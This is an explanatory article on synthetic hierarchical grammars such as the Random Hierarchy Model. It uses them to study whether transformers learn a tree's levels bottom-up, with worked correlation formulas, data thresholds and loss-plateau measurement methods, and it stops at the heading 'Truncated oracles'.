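# Synthetic grammars with a known hierarchy, and the order in which transformers learn its levels

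## Why a grammar with a known tree is needed

A synthetic grammar is a set of rules that generates strings of symbols. Researchers write the rules or draw them at random, then use the strings to train neural networks, especially transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each string comes with a tree that records which rule produced which part of it. The researcher has the tree, but the network receives only the string. Physicists, computer scientists and linguists use this setup to study whether a network learns the small pieces of a hierarchy first, the broadest distinctions first, or all levels together.

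### Why text cannot settle the question

Researchers have already made claims about learning order from ordinary text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) followed the features of language models through training. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to some recognisable pattern. Most features began to form around one specific point in training, and more complex patterns emerged later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features start as detectors of a single token (the word or word fragment a model reads as one unit) and develop into detectors of a whole group, such as nouns derived from verbs. This order does not by itself show that the model built the group out of its members.

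Nobody can check that conclusion against English, because the true hierarchy of concepts in English is unknown. People who call one pattern more abstract than another rely on judgement or on a linguistic theory. In English, a pattern's place in the hierarchy is also hard to separate from its frequency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, identifies corpus frequency as the main predictor of the order in which models acquire words. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, point out that short patterns in English, such as "the" followed by a noun, are also more common and more consistent than long ones such as "either ... or". A model that learns short patterns first may be following the hierarchy or just learning common patterns before rare ones, and an experimenter cannot easily tell which.

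The same difficulty affects work on categories. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Taxonomies* that researchers studying real entities cannot control which entities and properties a model has already seen together, and lack full control over the true taxonomy. They therefore invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree of depth three, and mixed sentences about them into the further training of real language models, at roughly 2–4% of the tokens. This gives a known tree for only a small part of the training data, whereas a synthetic grammar gives one for all of it.

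A researcher who uses a known grammar knows the structure of the data but not the mechanism that training produced. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field that tries to explain networks from their internal parts, warns that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. One remedy it lists is to test explanations on a toy network with handwritten weights, where the mechanism is certain. Even so, a known grammar offers more than most test data. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) observe in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* that the synthetic datasets used to evaluate interpretability methods typically have no hierarchical structure.

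### A grammar small enough to work by hand

*Random Language Model* (DeGiuli, 2018) defines a generative grammar as an alphabet of hidden symbols, an alphabet of observable symbols, and rules that replace some symbols with others. One begins with a start symbol and applies rules until only observable symbols remain. The grammar is context-free if every rule rewrites a single hidden symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each hidden symbol add up to 1.

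Here is one with four tokens, a, b, c and d, and four hidden symbols:

- F → X Y, with probability 1
- G → Y X, with probability 1
- X → a b or X → c d, with probability 1/2 each
- Y → a c or Y → d b, with probability 1/2 each

Each sentence starts with a coin toss between F and G. If the toss gives F, the only rule for F turns it into X Y. A second toss then turns X into, for example, a b, and a third turns Y into d b. The resulting sentence is "a b d b", and its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The grammar produces eight equally likely sentences, out of the 256 strings of length four that four tokens can form.

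The root of this sentence's tree is F, which has two children, X on the left and Y on the right. X is the parent of the tokens a and b, and Y is the parent of the tokens d and b. A level is a height in this tree, with tokens at level 0, X and Y at level 1, and F at level 2. (*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) numbers levels from the root down instead.) Tokens with the same parent are siblings, like the a and b under X. Tokens whose nearest common ancestor is higher up are cousins, like a and d, which share only the ancestor F.

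Five letters describe most of the grammars in this literature. Here v is the vocabulary size, m the number of rules per hidden symbol, s the number of children per rule, L the depth of the tree, and P the number of training examples. In the toy grammar, s and L are both 2, so each sentence has s^L = 4 tokens.

One way to train a network on these sentences is next-token prediction, in which the network reads a sentence from the left and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "d b a", a perfect predictor would give b a probability of 1, because "d b" can only come from Y, a sentence that opens with Y must continue with X, and an X that begins with a ends with b. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, simplify the task by training the network to predict only the last token of each sentence.

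In masked-token prediction, the experimenter hides a token anywhere in the sentence and the network predicts it from the tokens on both sides. In "a _ d b", the right-hand pair is a Y, so the left-hand pair is an X and the missing token is b.

In root classification, the network instead has to predict the symbol at the top of the tree. Given the whole sentence "a b d b", it should answer F. During training the experimenter gives it the right answers, and so does reveal one hidden symbol per sentence.

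Cross-entropy loss is the usual score for such predictions. It is the average, over the examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer:

loss = −(1/P) × Σ log₂ p(correct token | context)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A network that assigns equal probability to each of the four tokens scores 2 bits, and one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct token scores 0.

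Because the grammar is explicit, one can calculate the entropy floor for any part of the context, which is the lowest loss attainable from that part alone. The last token of the toy sentences is b half the time, c a quarter of the time and d a quarter of the time, so a predictor that ignores the context cannot do better than 1.5 bits. If the predictor uses the third token, which is the last token's sibling, the floor is 0.5 bits. This is because c is always followed by d, and d by b, but a, which fills the third place half the time, is followed by b or c with equal probability. Adding the two cousins lowers the floor to 0. One cannot do this calculation for English, because the true probabilities are unknown.

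### A known tree is not a known learning order

The tree is known because the experimenter wrote its rules, such as F → X Y. But the rules don't determine that a network will learn about X before F. That is a prediction about the learner, which researchers have to derive from the statistics of the data and then test.

There are three possible answers. In a bottom-up order the network learns lower levels first. On the toy grammar its loss would fall to 0.5 bits, stay there for a while, and then fall to 0 once it could use the cousins. In a simultaneous order all levels arrive together, and the loss would go from 1.5 bits to 0 without a halt in between. In a top-down order the higher levels come first. That may sound impossible, since F and G differ only in how they arrange X and Y, but single tokens carry some information about the root directly. Every toy sentence that begins with c has the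 root F, and every one that begins with d has the root G. A classifier that looks at nothing but the first token, and guesses when that token is a, would name the right root 75% of the time with nothing inside it that corresponds to X or Y. (This is also why a falling loss is weak evidence, taken alone, that a network has learned a particular level.)

Experiments on one family of grammars show that the order in which networks learn a tree's levels can change with the task, even when the kind of tree stays the same. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify roots and found that the networks learned all levels together as the training set grew. Cagnetta and Wyart used the same family of grammars but trained transformers to predict the last token. They calculated how much training data each deeper level would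 require, and the transformers improved in steps much as predicted, learning the levels from the bottom up.

"First" can mean two things here. In both of those studies, the networks learned from training sets of different sizes, and a level comes first if it can be learned from a smaller set. Other researchers save one model repeatedly during a single training run, and a level comes first if it appears after fewer steps. The two meanings roughly coincide when training never repeats an example. When examples repeat, the meanings may differ, so a result about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

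Even if a network learns short patterns before long ones, it may not build the long ones from the short ones. Saphra and Lopez wrote that bottom-up training "is not a given and must be verified", partly because easy short patterns might dominate the training signal and slow the learning of longer ones. To test whether networks build on patterns they already know, they trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. The data were random tokens plus one long-distance rule, in which an opening symbol was followed by a filler of fixed length and then a closing symbol. In one version of the data, the fillers also appeared many times elsewhere, so the network could memorise them; in the other, they did not. Networks trained on the first version learned the link between the two symbols sooner, but they predicted the closing symbol badly after unfamiliar fillers. This is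 decent evidence that LSTMs build longer patterns from shorter ones, but the experiment did not test transformers, and its data had a single rule rather than a full tree.

### Trees of parts and trees of kinds

Two sorts of hierarchy go by the name of tree, and "bottom-up" means something different in each.

A constituency tree shows how parts combine into wholes. In "either Socrates is mortal or not", the words "Socrates is mortal" form a unit within the longer construction. Cagnetta and colleagues describe images the same way, with a face made up of eyes, nose and mouth, and each of these made up of edges. A higher symbol covers a longer stretch of the sentence or a larger patch of the image, so bottom-up order goes from short stretches to long ones, or from small patches to large ones.

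A category tree groups things by kind. In an example from Sobotka and colleagues, the root divides into animals and plants, with dog and cat under animals and rose and tulip under plants. Dog and cat share more properties with each other than either shares with rose, but no sentence contains an animal that consists of a dog followed by a cat. Higher nodes in this tree cover larger sets of things that could fill the same place in a sentence, so learning it bottom-up means learning narrow categories before broad ones.

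It is easy to confuse a hierarchy of parts with a hierarchy of kinds, because a hidden symbol in a PCFG has features of both. X covers two positions in the sentence, and it also defines a class of pairs, "a b" and "c d", that can replace each other. The grammar's tree is still a hierarchy of parts, because F, one level up, contains an X and is not a broader kind of X. Claims about text also mix the two. *Crosscoding Through Time* describes detectors of single tokens turning into detectors of groups, which involves a hierarchy of kinds, while the "either ... or" rule belongs to a hierarchy of parts. A network could, without contradiction, learn short stretches before long ones and broad classes before narrow ones.

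For category trees, too, researchers had reason to expect either order. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, described two possible paths and built a grammar of nested word classes to decide between them. A learner on the over-generalising path first treats all the words in a broad class, such as verbs, alike and later learns the exceptions. A learner on the conservative path first learns how a particular verb such as "kick" behaves, and only later forms a general pattern for verbs with an object. Some studies of children support the conservative path, which is a reason to take it seriously for networks but not enough to predict that they follow it.

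### Where these grammars came from

The idea of studying deep learning on data from a known tree owes much to evolutionary biology. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, started from the tree of species, in which every node has a string, such as a DNA sequence, and each child copies its parent's string with random errors. Nodes also have nested labels, such as "dog" and then "German shepherd", so this is closer to a tree of kinds than to a tree of parts. He proved that in some settings an algorithm limited to simple summary statistics of the labelled data barely beats chance, while an efficient algorithm without that limit succeeds. He also said that the models were not appropriate for images or language.

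*A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018) extended the approach to images and to parts and wholes. Each image begins as a tiny picture whose "pixels" are classes such as sky or grass. Each class expands into a patch of lower-level classes such as edges and corners, and the expansion repeats until it reaches real pixels. The algorithm recovers the hidden levels one at a time from the bottom, by clustering patches that come from the same class. Because Malach and Shalev-Shwartz designed it to go layer by layer, their result doesn't show what a network does when it trains all its layers at once.

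Coming from statistical physics, DeGiuli asked what a typical grammar looks like when its rule weights are drawn at random. When the weights are nearly equal, the sentences are indistinguishable from noise, even though each has a valid tree. Structure appears as the weights become more unequal, a change DeGiuli described as a phase transition. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, argued that there is no such transition, and *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) has since reopened the question with a more complicated picture. The dispute is about the nature of the change. For learning order, it matters more that a tree can leave almost no trace in the sentences, so that a network has almost nothing to learn it from.

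Meanwhile, Saphra and Lopez were studying learning order in language models. In 2019 they found that LSTMs learn to encode local information, such as part of speech, well before the topic of a document, and a year later they ran their experiment with familiar fillers. The two lines of research came together in the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a family of grammars with a fixed, balanced tree and randomly drawn rules, in which no string of children has two possible parents. It was first used for root classification. Cagnetta and Wyart then applied it to token prediction and presented their theory as an explanation of the short-before-long order in LSTMs. In 2026 Parley and colleagues let the rules produce either two or three children, so the tree's shape varies between sentences and the network must also determine which tokens belong together.

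## Calculating the predicted order from the grammar

Anyone who knows a grammar's rules can calculate, before training a network, how much data a learner would need to detect each level of the tree. Cagnetta and Wyart derived their bottom-up order for the Random Hierarchy Model this way. A learner can use a statistical pattern only if it stands out from chance in the training set. In token prediction, patterns involving higher levels are weaker, so they take more data to detect. The same reasoning gives a different order when the task is to classify roots.

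### The Random Hierarchy Model

In a Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), every level from the tokens to the root has its own v symbols. Each hidden symbol has m rules, and each rule rewrites it as s symbols from the level below. All roots are equally probable, and the m rules for each symbol are too, so all sentences are equally likely.

The experimenter draws the rules at random once, before generating any data, and keeps them for the whole dataset. The ban on strings with two possible parents, known as unambiguity, limits how large m can be. There are v^s possible strings at each level, and v parents need m strings each, so vm cannot exceed v^s. In other words, m can be at most v^(s−1). (The toy grammar of the previous section is unambiguous but not quite an RHM, because F and G have one rule each while X and Y have two.)

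The numbers below all come from one grammar, with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, one of the settings in which Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers. Each sentence has eight tokens. Generating one takes a choice among 32 roots and then seven choices among eight rules, so there are 32 × 8^7, or about 67 million, sentences. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of eight tokens, so only one in 16,384 is a sentence, and a learner can predict tokens because the grammar excludes the rest.

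With s = 2 and v = 32, the limit on m is 32, and at the limit the grammar excludes nothing. A tiny example shows what happens then. Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, and two hidden symbols with these rules:

- S → a a or S → b b
- D → a b or D → b a

Here v, s and m are all 2, so m equals v^(s−1). If S and D are equally likely, then so are all four pairs, and the first token doesn't help predict the second. In larger RHMs at the limit, too, every string of tokens is a sentence and all of them are equally likely, so no predictor can do better than guess. The trees still exist, since each pair has exactly one parent and anyone who knows the rules can name it, but they can't be inferred from the statistics of the tokens.

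### How correlations fall with height

The trace in question is the correlation between tokens at two positions. For a token x at one position and a token y at the other, it is the difference between how often they occur together and how often they would do so if they were independent:

C(x, y) = P(x and y) − P(x) × P(y)

In the toy grammar, the third and fourth tokens are "c d" in a quarter of the sentences. Each token has a probability of 1/4 in its position, so the pair would have a probability of 1/16 if the two were independent. The correlation is the difference, 3/16. No sentence starts with c and ends with d, so the correlation for that pair in the first and last positions is −1/16.

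To get a single number for a pair of positions, Cagnetta and Wyart take the root mean square of C(x, y) over all v² combinations of tokens. This number is C_l when the nearest common ancestor of the two positions is at level l. C_1 is the typical correlation between siblings, and C_2 and C_3 are typical correlations between cousins.

One can find C_1 by counting rules. There are vm rules at level 1, and each accounts for roughly 1/(vm) of the strings at a given place in the sentence. They have v² combinations of x and y to cover, so on average a combination occurs in m/v of the rules. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs from one combination to another, with a variance of about (m/v) × (1 − m/v^(s−1)). The last factor appears because no two rules may use the same string. When the rules use up all v^s strings, every combination occurs equally often and there is no variation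 left. Dividing by (vm)² turns the variance of the count into the variance of a probability:

C_1² = (1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³m)

In the worked grammar, 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are rules. Each of these pairs occurs about four times as often as it would if the tokens were independent, and the other 768 never occur. The formula gives C_1 ≈ 0.0017.

Cousins are correlated only because their parents are. Each token can occupy a given place under about m different parents, so the correlation between two cousins is an average over about m² pairs of parents. Some of those pairs have positive correlations and others negative ones, which largely cancel. An average of m² such numbers is typically smaller than the numbers themselves by a factor of m. The same thing happens again at each further level, which gives

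C_l = √[(1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³ m^(2l−1))]

For the worked grammar, C_2 is therefore about 0.0002 and C_3 about 0.00003. The last token of a sentence has the strongest correlation with its sibling, the token next to it. Its correlation is eight times smaller with each of the two tokens before that, and another eight times smaller with each of the first four tokens. The correlation falls in steps rather than smoothly with distance because it depends on the height of the two tokens' lowest common ancestor.

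Cagnetta and Wyart derive this formula through a much longer calculation that averages over all the ways of drawing the rules, and it becomes exact only when v and m are large. They treat the hidden symbols at each level as equally frequent, although in any one grammar the frequencies vary by a relative amount of order 1/√m, about a third when m is 8. They also measured the correlations in data from a grammar of practical size, with v = 32 and m = 8, and found steps that matched the formula.

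### How much data each level needs

A learner doesn't have the true probabilities and must estimate them from P training sentences. A typical combination of two tokens has a probability of about 1/v², so it turns up about P/v² times, and chance moves that count up or down by about its square root. Dividing by P gives the error in the estimated probability:

noise = 1/√(v²P) = (v²P)^(−1/2)

The learner cannot detect a correlation much smaller than this noise, which is about 0.0003 with 10,000 sentences from the worked grammar. The correlation between siblings is more than five times larger than the noise, but the correlation between the nearest cousins is smaller than it. The learner can therefore detect the last token's dependence on the seventh token but not yet its dependence on the sixth. Cagnetta and Wyart describe this as an effective context window. The network receives all seven preceding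 tokens, but its training set is only large enough to make one of them useful.

Setting C_l equal to the noise and solving for P gives the number of examples at which level l comes into view:

P_l = 1/(v² C_l²) = v m^(2l−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

(The published version has C_l without the square in the middle expression. This must be a misprint, since the final expression there is the same as here.)

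For the worked grammar, the thresholds are about 341 examples for level 1, 21,800 for level 2 and 1.4 million for level 3. Each is m² = 64 times the one before. The numerator is the number of ways the grammar can produce two tokens with a common ancestor at level l. There are v choices for the ancestor and m for its rule, and each further level down requires a choice among m rules on each of the two branches.

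The thresholds rise steeply with m. With 11 rules per hidden symbol instead of 8, they are about 536, 64,900 and 7.9 million. As m approaches 32, the denominator goes to zero and all three thresholds go to infinity, which is consistent with the signal disappearing at m = 32.

The thresholds P_l are approximate, because nothing special happens when signal and noise are exactly equal. A network could need several times P_l examples, or get some benefit from fewer. The count also assumes that the network predicts only the last token of each sentence, so it does not carry over directly to a network trained to predict every token. The ratio between successive thresholds is a safer prediction than their absolute values, because a constant factor common to all levels would cancel out.

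### From correlations to hidden symbols

Detecting a correlation between two tokens differs from representing the symbols above them, but Cagnetta and Wyart argue that the first leads to the second through a kind of sorting that is easy to follow in the toy grammar.

Counts of how often each left-hand pair of the toy grammar occurs with each last token are enough to sort the four pairs into two groups, without knowing the hidden symbols. After "a b" or "c d", the last token is b half the time and c half the time. After "a c" or "d b", it is b half the time and d half the time. One group contains the pairs that X generates, and the other contains the pairs that Y generates.

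This works because the grammar is context-free. Once X has been generated, the choice between "a b" and "c d" does not affect the rest of the sentence. Strings with the same parent, which this literature calls synonyms, must therefore have the same correlations with any token outside them. Strings with different parents can also have the same correlations. If the rule for G were G → Y Y instead of G → Y X, the right-hand half of every sentence would be a Y, and the last token would not help distinguish pairs produced by X from pairs produced by Y. When the rules are random and there are many symbols, exact coincidences like this are unlikely, though it is still an assumption that the differences are large enough to detect.

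The sorting needs no more data than detecting correlations between single tokens, even though a particular string of tokens is rarer than a particular token. Replacing a token outside the last token's own group with a whole string of s tokens reduces both the correlation with the last token and the noise by a factor of √m, so the thresholds stay the same.

In the worked grammar, the sorting would proceed as follows:

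- Above P_1, the learner can predict the eighth token from the seventh. This requires no hidden symbols.
- Above P_2, it can sort the pairs that occur in the fifth and sixth places by their correlations with the eighth token. The groups correspond to the level-1 symbol above those places.
- Above P_3, it can do the same for the first and second places and for the third and fourth. It then has two more level-1 symbols, and by sorting pairs of these it can recover the level-2 symbol above the first half of the sentence.

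The second round of sorting above P_3 needs no extra data, because a hidden symbol correlates more strongly with the last token than its children do. The learner can then predict the eighth token from the seventh token, one level-1 symbol and one level-2 symbol, without any other details of the first six tokens.

A model could instead memorise the strings. An n-gram model predicts a token by looking up how often each string of n tokens has occurred, so its training set must contain nearly all the strings. The number of different strings under a symbol at level l is about v × m^((s^l−1)/(s−1)), which is exponential in the length of the string. P_l grows much more slowly. In the worked grammar, each new level doubles the length of the string and multiplies P_l by 64, so the data requirement grows as the sixth power of the length.

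Counting all strings of eight tokens would take about 67 million examples, the entire language, while sorting would take 1.4 million. If the grammar had a fourth level, counting would take about 10^15 examples and sorting about 89 million.

For short strings, however, the two strategies need about the same amount of data. When s is 2, the exponents of m are 1, 3 and 7 for counting and 1, 3 and 5 for sorting, so the amount of data distinguishes the strategies only from the third level up. A network that improves at around 21,800 examples may have discovered level-1 symbols, but it may equally well have memorised strings of four tokens. An experiment on a shallow grammar with s = 2 could therefore confirm the predicted thresholds perfectly without showing that the network represents any hidden symbol, which is one reason to look inside the network as well as at its loss.

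### The loss at each level

The calculation also predicts how well a network should do once it can use the structure up to a given level. Let N_l be the average number of tokens that could be the last token, given the other tokens under the same level-l ancestor. Before the network can use any context, all v tokens are possible, so N_0 = v.

Next, suppose the learner uses the siblings. The true last token is always compatible with them. Each of the other v − 1 tokens is compatible only if it completes another legal string. The probability of this is (mv − 1)/(v^s − 1), the fraction of strings other than the true one that are legal. In the worked grammar this is about a quarter, so N_1 = 1 + 31 × 255/1,023, or about 8.7.

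With cousins in view as well, the last token's parent can no longer be any of the v symbols at level 1. By the same argument one level up, only N_1 of them remain possible, so there are about m × N_1 legal strings to consider instead of mv. Repeating this at each level gives

N_l = 1 + (v − 1)(m N_(l−1) − 1)/(v^s − 1)

The remaining candidates are about equally likely, and the corresponding loss is at most the logarithm of N_l. Cagnetta and Wyart use natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

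| Highest level in use | Context tokens in use | Typical correlation C_l | Examples needed P_l | Upper bound on the loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0017 | 341 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0002 | 21,800 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.00003 | 1.4 million | 0.54 |

These numbers are upper bounds on the entropy floor, because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms. For example, if half of all contexts leave one candidate and the other half leave three, the average is two, and its logarithm is 0.69, but the true average loss is only 0.55. A loss somewhat below 1.13 therefore doesn't prove that the network has begun to use level 3. For an experiment on a particular grammar, the exact floor is a better reference point.

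The loss also never reaches zero, no matter how deep the tree is, because sometimes more than one token is compatible with the rest of the sentence. For the worked parameters, the bound would level off at about 0.25 nats.

In a deep tree, the steps would together approximate a smooth curve. Each new level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining avoidable loss to about a quarter. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the avoidable loss falls roughly as P^(−1/3) once it is small. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that sudden jumps in ability and smooth power laws, often treated as rival descriptions of how language models improve, could thus be the same process seen at different scales. They also conjecture that the link between correlations and usable context holds for real text, which needs to be tested separately.

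The sharpness of the steps depends on the simplifications of the RHM. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the stepwise correlations to three of them: the fixed shape of the tree, the equal probabilities of the rules and the absence of ambiguity. Unequal rule probabilities can change whether a model learns the levels one after another.

### Why root classification has a single threshold

Now suppose the task is root classification, with the same trees and sentences as before. Let n_c be the number of classes, which is 32 in the worked grammar if each root symbol is its own class.

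A learner can again sort pairs of tokens into groups of synonyms, this time by how often each pair occurs with each class. The amount of data this takes depends on how much these frequencies differ between groups. The first two tokens have one possible parent at level 1. That parent can be the first child of about eight level-2 symbols, each of which can be the first child of about eight roots. The class profile of a pair, meaning the probability of each class given that pair, is therefore an average over about 64 routes to the top of the tree. This averaging makes the profiles similar, so those of two pairs that are not synonyms differ by only about 1/√64, or 1/8.

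There are 256 legal pairs, and with P sentences the learner sees each of them about P/256 times in the first two places. The chance error in a profile is therefore about √(256/P). This falls to 1/8 when P is 256 × 64 = 16,384. In general the threshold is

P* ≈ n_c m^L

Higher levels would be easier to learn if the learner could observe them directly. Two adjacent level-1 symbols at the start of the sentence have about eight routes to the root instead of 64, so their profiles would differ by about 1/√8, and about 2,000 sentences would be enough to sort them. Two level-2 symbols determine the root, so a few hundred sentences would be enough for them. The signal is strongest at the top of the tree and weakest at the bottom, but the learner has to start at the bottom because its only input is tokens.

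This is why all the levels share one threshold in training set size. With fewer than about 16,000 examples, the learner cannot identify the level-1 symbols, which it needs in order to use the stronger signals higher up. With more examples, it can identify them and already has ample data for every level above. A network might still learn the levels from the bottom up within a single training run.

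Predicting the root differs from predicting a token because the targets sit at different positions in the tree. A token's nearest relatives give the learner the strongest signal, and each step up to a more distant common ancestor adds two branches to the path, which multiplies the number of examples needed by m². The path to the root runs in only one direction, so each level multiplies that number by m. In the worked grammar, 16,384 labelled examples are enough to make every level of the tree detectable, while last-token prediction requires about 85 times as many.

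The difference is largest at m = v^(s−1), where the thresholds for token prediction are infinite. The threshold for classification is still finite, because pairs of tokens can have different parents even when no token helps to predict another, as "a a" and "a b" do in the example above. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on grammars at this limit, with s = 2, and deep networks learned to classify the roots.

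They also measured the threshold directly, defining P* as the size of the smallest training set that brings test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. They trained convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter at every position) with one more layer than the tree has levels. Across different depths and numbers of rules, P* followed n_c m^L closely and did not otherwise depend on the vocabulary size. Fully connected networks gave similar results, provided they had more layers than the tree has levels.

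Networks with only two layers, trained on grammars at the limit, instead needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of sentences, much as an n-gram model would. Deep networks failed in a similar way when Cagnetta and colleagues set them up so that their internal features barely changed during training. So the threshold depends on both the data, whose statistics determine when the sorting becomes possible, and the network, which must be able to do it.

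### Which parts have a proof

The argument so far shows that a learner could work out the grammar's levels from the bottom up with a certain amount of data. It doesn't prove that a network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, does so. Cagnetta and colleagues proved for a simplified architecture that a network becomes insensitive to exchanging synonyms when the correlations with the class become detectable.

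*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn to classify the roots of an RHM from about m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. This confirms half of an earlier conjecture. The other half, that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, is still supported only by experiments and informal arguments.

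Ren and colleagues use a network with one layer for each level of the tree. Each layer takes the representations of s neighbouring symbols, passes them through a fixed random transformation that pushes different strings far apart, and then applies trainable weights. They train the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the tokens. Each layer learns to predict the root from the first string at its own level, using new examples. During this training, the layers below it stay fixed and the layers above it are not used. Training a single layer is an ordinary regression problem with one best solution, which gradient descent is sure to find.

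In this way, a layer learns approximately the class profile of each string. Synonyms have the same profile, so they get nearly the same representation, and the next layer can treat them as one symbol. This is the sorting argument in a form that can be proved. Most of the proof shows that the small errors of one layer do not grow as they pass through the next. The number of examples required at each level is proportional to m raised to that level's distance from the root, so the bottom level needs the most and dominates the total, as the heuristic argument suggests.

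The theorem has two assumptions about the grammar. No legal string may be much rarer than the average, and strings with different parents must have profiles that differ by a minimum amount, which shrinks by a factor of √m with each level down from the root. Ren and colleagues prove that random rules very probably satisfy the assumption about profiles, but only when v and m grow in proportion to the logarithm of the sentence length and the number of levels grows slightly more slowly. They also draw the rules so that all symbols are equally common in first position. This simplifies the analysis, and they say it can only weaken the signal.

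The main limitation for studying learning order is that the layers learn from the bottom up because Ren and colleagues train them in that order, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz did with their clustering algorithm. The theorem therefore establishes that bottom-up learning works and how much data it needs, but not that a network would learn in this order if all its layers were trained at once. The network is also given s in advance, and its layers match the groups of siblings exactly. The guaranteed sample size is too large to be useful for a small grammar, because it includes a factor of v²m², which is 65,536 in the worked case, on top of the m^L that the heuristic argument predicts.

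The case is weaker still for transformers that predict tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have not proved a connection between their sorting strategy and the amount of data that deep networks need under gradient descent. The theorem of June 2026 does not fill this gap, because it concerns classification, where a single threshold covers all levels, and a convolutional network with the tree's shape built in. A transformer has to learn which tokens are siblings, and its layers are all trained together. The thresholds predicted for it, P_1, P_2 and P_3, follow from a plausible argument about what the data make it possible to learn, and only experiments can show whether transformers learn the levels at those thresholds.

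## Measuring which level a model has reached

To test the predicted thresholds, an experimenter has to find out which levels of the tree a network can use at a given moment. The experimenter knows the tree but has to infer what the network has learned of it from its predictions and internal activity, using five main methods. Some of these would make almost any network that eventually learns the grammar appear to learn it from the bottom up, so it matters whether each method could have shown a different order. All five suit trees of parts. For trees of kinds, one can measure how much probability a model gives to a whole class of words.

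### Loss plateaus and entropy floors

The simplest way to measure the level is to use the loss curve. The experimenter calculates the lowest loss possible when predicting the last token from its siblings alone (the conditional entropy), then from its siblings and nearest cousins, and so on, and checks whether the model's loss plateaus at those values.

Cagnetta and Wyart's formula gives only upper bounds on these floors. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, compute the exact floors of each grammar they generate by summing over its hidden symbols. Their trees have four tokens and two levels, like the toy grammar, but the rules have random, unequal probabilities. They write H₁ for the floor given the sibling and H₂ for the floor given all three preceding tokens. To compare vocabularies of different sizes, they rescale the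 loss:

rescaled loss = (loss − H₁) / (ln v − H₁)

This value is 1 for a network that guesses uniformly and 0 for one that uses the sibling perfectly and ignores the cousins. It becomes negative once the network also uses the cousins. For deeper trees, one can run an exact inference algorithm on many sampled sentences and average its loss, as Parley (2026) does in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*.

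A plateau in the loss does not always correspond to a level. Parley trained transformers on grammars in which a hidden symbol can have either two or three children, so a sentence may end in a group of two tokens or a group of three. The last three tokens often don't determine which, and a network that uses only those tokens has to allow for both. With eight symbols per level and a quarter of all possible strings legal, Parley's formulas give a loss of about 1.21 nats for such a network, and about 0.69 for one that can recognise a group of three. The transformers plateaued at both values while predicting the token from the same bottom-level rules, so counting plateaus would give four levels for a tree that has three.

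A missing plateau is not conclusive either. If a network learns the cousins soon after the siblings, the plateau may be too short to see. The experimenter can change the grammar to something that should lengthen the plateau, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, and look again.

### Why crossing times always come in the same order

When there is no clear plateau, the times at which the loss passes each floor do not show the order of learning. In the toy grammar, a network that guesses uniformly has a loss of 2 bits, the sibling floor is 0.5 bits, and the full-context floor is 0. Every loss curve that gets from 2 to 0 passes 0.5 on the way, whatever the network learned first.

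Suppose a network learns to use the cousins before the sibling. From the first two tokens, it can infer whether the right-hand pair comes from X or Y. That leaves two equally likely last tokens, so its loss stops falling at 1 bit. When it later learns to use the sibling as well, its loss falls to 0, crossing the sibling floor just before reaching 0. The crossing times would wrongly suggest that the network learned to use the sibling first.

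The order of the crossing times is fixed before training because the floors are nested. The full context includes the sibling, so its floor cannot be higher than the sibling's, and the same is true of every larger subtree in a deeper grammar. The height of a plateau is better evidence of the order of learning, because a network that learned the cousins first would plateau at 1 bit instead of 0.5.

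Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta define two learning times. The first is the step at which the loss has fallen halfway from its value for a uniform guess to H₁, and the second is the step at which it has fallen halfway from H₁ to H₂. On the toy grammar, the loss at these steps would be 1.25 and 0.25 bits. The definitions work with or without a plateau, so they can be used to compare grammars that have one with grammars that don't. But the first time can never be later than the second, so their order is not evidence of learning in stages. The evidence is that the loss stays at H₁ for a long time and that the ratio between the two times grows with the vocabulary. Both are true of only some of their grammars.

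The exact rate of growth is less certain because it depends on the threshold for counting a level as learned. For one set of grammars, the first learning time grew roughly in proportion to v (an exponent of 1.05) when the threshold was set halfway through the drop, but the exponent was 1.45 when it was set with only a tenth of the drop remaining.

### Truncated oracles

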